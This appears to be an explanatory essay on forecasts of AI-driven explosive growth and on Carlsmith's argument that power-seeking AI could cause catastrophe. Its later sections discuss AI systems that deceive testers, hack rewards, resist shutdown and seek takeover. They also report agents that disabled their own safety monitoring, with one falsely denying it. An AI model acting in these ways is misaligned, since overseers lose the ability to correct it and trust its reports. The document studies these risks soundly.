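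He first attacked the argument that the growth rate has risen tenfold before and so might do so again. The size of the past jump depends on how slow growth was in ancient times, which nobody knows. If the earlier rate was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He thought history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the exact ratio was fragile and said he would rely on it less, but he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have wrongly ruled out 3% growth by the same reasoning. That example shows that 30% growth shouldn't be dismissed as absurd, though it gives no reason to expect it.

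Jones's main objection was that the tasks AI can't do would hold back everything else. Farming has become so productive that in 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But as food got cheap, farming shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent, and spending moved to things that are hard to improve, such as mending a broken limb. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year, yet overall growth has not sped up and may have slowed. Even automating a task completely may not help much. For example, a million more self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse.

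Davidson replied that AI could supply a great deal before reaching these limits. Copies of a single expert system could provide as much medical advice, teaching or legal help as people wanted, without new roads or buildings. Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much this would be worth. Jones calculated that if AI did half of the economy's tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple.

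The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily people can make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti give a formula for its effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

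With s at one half, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity σ | Output multiplied by | Years of 30% growth this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's value | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.37, implied by Ben Jones's 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 2/3, Davidson's value | 4 | 5.3 |

Even on Davidson's figure, automating half the economy would allow only about five years of explosive growth. For that growth to continue, AI would have to automate more tasks before the gains from the first half ran out. Davidson thought it might, by designing robots or by inventing something people would pay a great deal for, such as a way to live much longer. He also argued that growth can keep accelerating even if some tasks are never automated, provided machines take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

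Jones raised two other sources of delay. Scientific theories need testing, and an AI that needed a bigger particle collider would have to wait for it to be built. People whose skills or equipment lost value would also resist, and doctors, lawyers and public employees have organisations that can block change. Davidson conceded that politics could cause significant delay, but thought a single region that allowed full automation would grow so fast that others would copy it or become a tiny part of the world economy. That answers the political objection better than the scientific one, because even a region with no regulations would have to wait for the results of experiments.

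Jones and Davidson came closer to agreeing on how long such growth could last. Jones found 30% annual growth more plausible for a decade than for a century. A century of it would multiply income by about 250 billion. Davidson agreed that such growth was less plausible over longer periods.

### Signs in the economy

If explosive growth were close, some part of the economy should already show signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether information technology was leading the United States towards explosive growth, using figures such as wages, productivity and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. On data up to about 2014, five tests pointed away from explosive growth. The other two showed a trend towards it, but one so slow that a simple extrapolation put explosive growth around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before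 2040, but not against it in the second half of the century.

A related objection, that no sector of the economy was growing at anything like 30% a year, was no longer true by 2026. The AI company Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). This was about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial site 财经网 in *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026).

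At the third-quarter rate, these sales come to about $68 billion a year, still less than a tenth of one per cent of world output. If they kept multiplying by twelve each year, they would exceed today's world output in about three years, so growth has to slow, and Nolan reports that it already had. Revenue also overstates what a company adds to the economy. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so other companies count much of the same money as their own sales.

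Davidson had said the sign to look for was fast growth in a sector that could come to make up most of the economy. A boom in AI sales fits that description only if AI can eventually do most kinds of work, which sales figures can't establish. Rising spending on AI does weaken the comparison with farming, where higher productivity reduced the sector's share of spending. But a new product's share of spending can grow for years before its price falls and the share shrinks again.

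World economic growth has not sped up. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025, and 3.4% for 2027, as Kurtenbach reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). AI affected these figures mainly through companies' heavy spending on equipment, which offset the damage from high energy prices, according to Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF also modelled a case in which AI investment pays off sooner and better than expected, and found that world output in 2029 would be only 0.6% higher than in its main forecast, as the newspaper 中国证券报 reported in *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026).

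### Weak links and feedback loops

Jones and Tonetti turned the bottleneck objection into a full model of the American economy, in which "weak links" are the tasks that hold back the rest. In their account, automation explains most past growth because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, private-sector productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

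They then let machines automate research as well as production, and ran two versions of the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster version starts with growth of 4.2% a year. The IMF expected American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, so the economy was not yet on that path.

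The model's weakest point is its measure of automation, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT how many tasks industries had automated each year. When they halved those figures, the estimated minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Critics object more to the assumed speed of future automation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Chad Jones supposes, and growth therefore to reach at least 30% by 2040. Chad Jones himself calls faster growth "distinctly possible" in *AI and Our Economic Future*.

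Davidson's later work focuses on AI that automates AI research. Better AI systems would design still better ones, which might happen long before machines could do most other jobs. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether AI improves faster than further improvements get harder to find. Researchers express this as a number, r. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because doubling research effort more than doubles what the same computers can do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if nothing else slowed it. The most obvious obstacle is a shortage of computing power for experiments, and the evidence on that is mixed.

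Much faster progress in AI would not necessarily make the economy grow much faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect the two with a model in which discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, they fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth rises without limit within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model when automation is fast and complete enough, so the two groups disagree less about the theory than about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

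They differ over where automation has to happen. In their review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would greatly raise growth even if people still did the research, but automating research alone might not. On that view, how fast AI and robots take over ordinary work, including physical work, matters more than how fast AI improves itself.

Most economists expect neither version of explosive growth. In a survey that Davidson discussed in 2021, every expert was 90% confident that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. He suspected they might have answered differently if asked about advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked 69 economists about it for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in a survey that ended in February 2026. They expected American growth of 2.5% a year. They also considered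 a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than humans. They gave this scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%.

Asking about AI therefore raised the forecasts by much less than Davidson's argument would suggest. The economists gave several reasons, including the decades businesses took to make good use of electricity and computers, the time needed to build power stations, and the lack of any precedent for a rich country sustaining growth above 10%. Davidson had answered the point about precedent in 2021, but he admitted that he could not rule out delays like the first two.

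## Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could end in catastrophe

AI could be dangerous even if the economy never grew by 30% a year. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely people were to permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. In the draft he released that April, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind at about 5%. He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to be alive then.

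Carlsmith considers only one way AI might go badly wrong, which he calls misaligned power-seeking. By this he means active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power, in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. He imagines a system that runs the electricity grid for two towns, with a flaw in its objectives that makes it cut off one of them during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but engineers could notice the fault and fix it. They would have a much worse problem if the system sought power by hacking into other computers to improve its planning, or by blocking their attempts to remove it from the grid.

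### Why an AI system might seek power

The argument is about APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict what would happen if the system gained or lost power over people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans ahead but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. An APS system does not have to be an AGI, and it could consist of many smaller programs working together.

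Power is useful for almost any objective. A system that runs a company and a system that searches for new drugs could both do more with extra money and computers, and neither could do anything once switched off. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means. Carlsmith uses a limited version of this idea. He expects that an APS system that plans in pursuit of flawed objectives will, by default, seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances.

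Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams nevertheless learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith grants that the environment was simple and that the AIs may not have been planning in his sense.

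One objection is that most people are intelligent and strategically aware, yet do not try to take over the world. Carlsmith replies that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power people seek depends on how easily they can get it, and a very capable AI system might get it easily. He takes more seriously the possibility that developers could train AI systems not to seek power, since evolution did not select against it in humans. But a system trained this way would have to keep ignoring plans that were useful according to its own model.

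### The six premises

Carlsmith divides the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier claims are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
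| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure draws on forecasts such as Cotra's. For the second, Carlsmith argues that many valuable jobs, such as running a business or a series of experiments, seem to need planning and an understanding of the world. He doubts this mainly because collections of narrow programs might do these jobs instead. People have often assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as a human to do a task, and he thinks they have usually been wrong.

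The third premise is that AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than systems that do but still seem attractive to deploy. Developers usually train AI systems by rewarding a measurable stand-in for what they want, and systems find ways to score well without doing what the developers intended. One program, rewarded for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, went in circles hitting the same targets. Even a perfect measure might produce the wrong objective. If the exit of every training maze has a green arrow beside it, a program may learn to look for green arrows. Developers would find such errors hard to spot inside a system they don't understand, and a system that planned to misbehave later would have a reason to behave well during tests.

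On the other hand, a system only has to be safe in the situations it will actually meet. Developers could give it narrow skills or short-term objectives, keep it away from sensitive equipment, and train it heavily against any power-seeking they observe. To deceive them successfully, a system would also need long-term goals and something to gain from being deployed, and testers looking for deception would have to miss it. Carlsmith considers it very difficult to build a system that would not seek power in any circumstances. He is much less sure that it is difficult to build one that does not seek power in the situations it will meet, which is why he gives this premise only 40%.

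Carlsmith worries about systems that are extremely useful and seem well behaved, since nobody would knowingly release one that misbehaved so much that it was useless. He compares them to a genetically engineered species of chimpanzee, cleverer than humans, that would design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, people would find it very hard to leave the chimpanzees in the laboratory. Companies and governments that refused their help would fall behind those that accepted it. As more organisations became able to build APS systems, it would also become more likely that at least one would be reckless.

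The main reason to doubt the fourth premise is that smaller failures should come first. In these "warning shots", as Carlsmith calls them, operators catch a weak system lying to them or trying to escape from a test environment. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to act before the damage became that large. But they might respond by training the system only to avoid lies they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so the warnings might stop even though the problem remained. Carlsmith points out that governments had decades of warning about climate change and still failed to stop it.

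An AI failure could also do a trillion dollars of damage without people losing control of the world. An AI system that tried to take over would need computers, money, factories or human helpers, and it would face security measures and other AI systems, many of them working for people. After a frightening accident, governments might ban whole classes of systems, as several countries cut back nuclear power. Carlsmith thinks these obstacles and responses could well be enough to prevent a takeover. They might fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to react, or if safe systems stayed more expensive or less capable than unsafe ones. People could also lose power to many AI systems that competed with one another, as chimpanzees have lost it to humans.

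Carlsmith spends little time on the sixth premise. He doubts the view that sufficiently intelligent systems would come to share good values, in which case a future under their control might not be a disaster. He accepts that people may one day be right to share power with AI, but wants them to choose it knowingly.

### How much the answer moves

The 5% estimate is sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried his own high and low values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate was now above 10%. He did not attribute the increase to particular premises, and small changes to several of them could have produced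 it.

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, gave estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half were 2% or lower. The reviewers' form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, invited rough subjective probabilities for imprecise claims, so small differences between their answers mean little.

In a later project funded by Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to assess the same premises. They first read the report and made their forecasts alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and updated their answers in May 2023. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's figures and those of three reviewers: the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

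| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 25% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% | 95% | 98% |
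| Overall | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 30% | 65% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplied together, their figures give a 42% chance that all three hold, including those about strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. Carlsmith's give 21%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was lower because they expected people to contain the damage. Aschenbrenner also thought failures would be fairly easy to correct, with help from other AI systems, good computer security and control over computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected failures to spread much further.

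Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' view. He had found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he pointed out that nobody yet knew how good such forecasters were at questions set decades ahead. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which a forecasting record counts for less. That is reasonable, but most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise, where the superforecasters' estimate was an eighth of his. That premise involves how people and institutions react to accidents, which is much closer to the questions on which the superforecasters earned their reputation.

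### The objection to multiplying steps

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that multiplying the probabilities of separate premises pushed the answer down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares 2021), he gave 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of a three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that even this was too low. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, and the effect of that caution grows with each premise. If the right figure for each of six premises is 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who cautiously says 70% each time will get 12%.

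People may also fail to properly imagine the earlier premises being true. A world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage is probably one where alignment is very hard and governments have responded badly, so the next step should look more likely than it does today. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because of this worry.

Lifland objected to the framing of the question. Each added condition makes catastrophe seem less likely when people ask what must go wrong for it to happen, but makes safety seem less likely when they ask what must go right for the world to become safe. With six requirements for safety, each 80% likely given the others, the chance of meeting them all is 26%. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must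 all hold, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions could cause the catastrophe.

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He argued that using fewer steps can hide how many things a conclusion requires, and he tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The match is weak evidence against bias, because he chose the figures to agree with the longer version. He also acknowledged that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for example if a dangerous system escaped before anyone decided to deploy it, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

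The objection applies much more to some premises than to others. Catastrophe could happen without strong incentives, or even if alignment were fairly easy and someone was careless. But AI cannot permanently disempower humanity without first doing great damage or taking a great deal of power, so almost any path to catastrophe includes the stages described in the fourth and fifth premises. Multiplying the probabilities of those two premises is correct, provided each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

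Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from different expectations about the world. Soares expects little time between the first sufficiently capable system and disaster, and expects developers to respond badly. He thinks that if a system drew up plans to kill everyone, developers might just retrain it until the plans stopped appearing. Carlsmith replied that such a discovery would cause much more alarm than Soares supposed, and said he expected years of useful work on weaker systems first.

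### Whether goals lead to catastrophic power-seeking

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate of the twelve reviewers, including only 0.1% for the third premise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), he argues that defenders of the argument conflate three claims: that power would help agents reach many goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with slightly wrong goals might have similar scruples, so defenders of the last claim have to show that its goals would be wrong enough to outweigh them.

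Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put part of the argument on a mathematical footing in 2021. They define the power of a position s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in that position, V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from there with the best plan, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much later rewards count. The average covers the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that positions with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards, and that keeping options open therefore tends to be the best plan.

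A small example shows why this matters for switching AI off. Suppose an agent that cares about the long run can either shut down for good or settle permanently in one of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and we can't learn those by counting agents. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, however many other agents would not. The count matters only if training is about as likely to produce one set of goals as another, but developers train systems to make some goals more likely. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By Turner's reasoning,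 most agents would then choose to go there. If they would, the danger has an easy fix. If they would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, the number of options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. A world without active humans might offer an agent fewer options, because it would have fewer others to deal with.

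These objections weaken Turner's theorem more than Carlsmith's argument, which never assumes that goals are random. Carlsmith also treats how much power an AI system would gain as a separate question. Even if power-seeking AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage, he gives only a 40% chance that it would go on to disempower humanity. Thorstad's point still shows that much depends on the third premise, because a small flaw in a system's goals would not be enough to establish it.

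He argues that such severe flaws are unlikely because language models show moral understanding. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone alive tumours to cure cancer quickly, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But Carlsmith had already distinguished understanding what people want from pursuing it, since a system can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else when it has a task to finish.

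### Evidence from AI agents

Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence found many examples of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. Since then, AI companies have deployed agents that work on long tasks and have access to real computer systems. That supports Carlsmith's second premise, since companies have found planning useful enough to build it in on purpose. If we treat the first two premises as certain and keep the 2021 values for the rest, the overall probability of catastrophe rises from 5.1% to 9.9%.

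By October 2026 OpenAI had published a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These cases are evidence for the third premise, because a leading developer failed to prevent them despite strong reasons to do so. But a harmful, unintended action counts as power-seeking only if the agent gains or keeps control because that control helps it reach some objective. An agent that breaks into a database to finish a task may have no further use for the access.

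Two of OpenAI's cases come closer to power-seeking as Carlsmith describes it, since his examples include resisting monitoring and lying to people. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent might remove a monitor because the monitor is in the way of its current task, or to gain more freedom later, and a single incident may look the same in either case. Researchers would learn more by checking whether agents also remove monitors when doing so doesn't help with the current task.

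The cases provide much less evidence about the last three premises. They caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and OpenAI found and disclosed them, which is how warning shots are supposed to work. A fall in the number of incidents would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that their systems had become better at predicting what people would notice.
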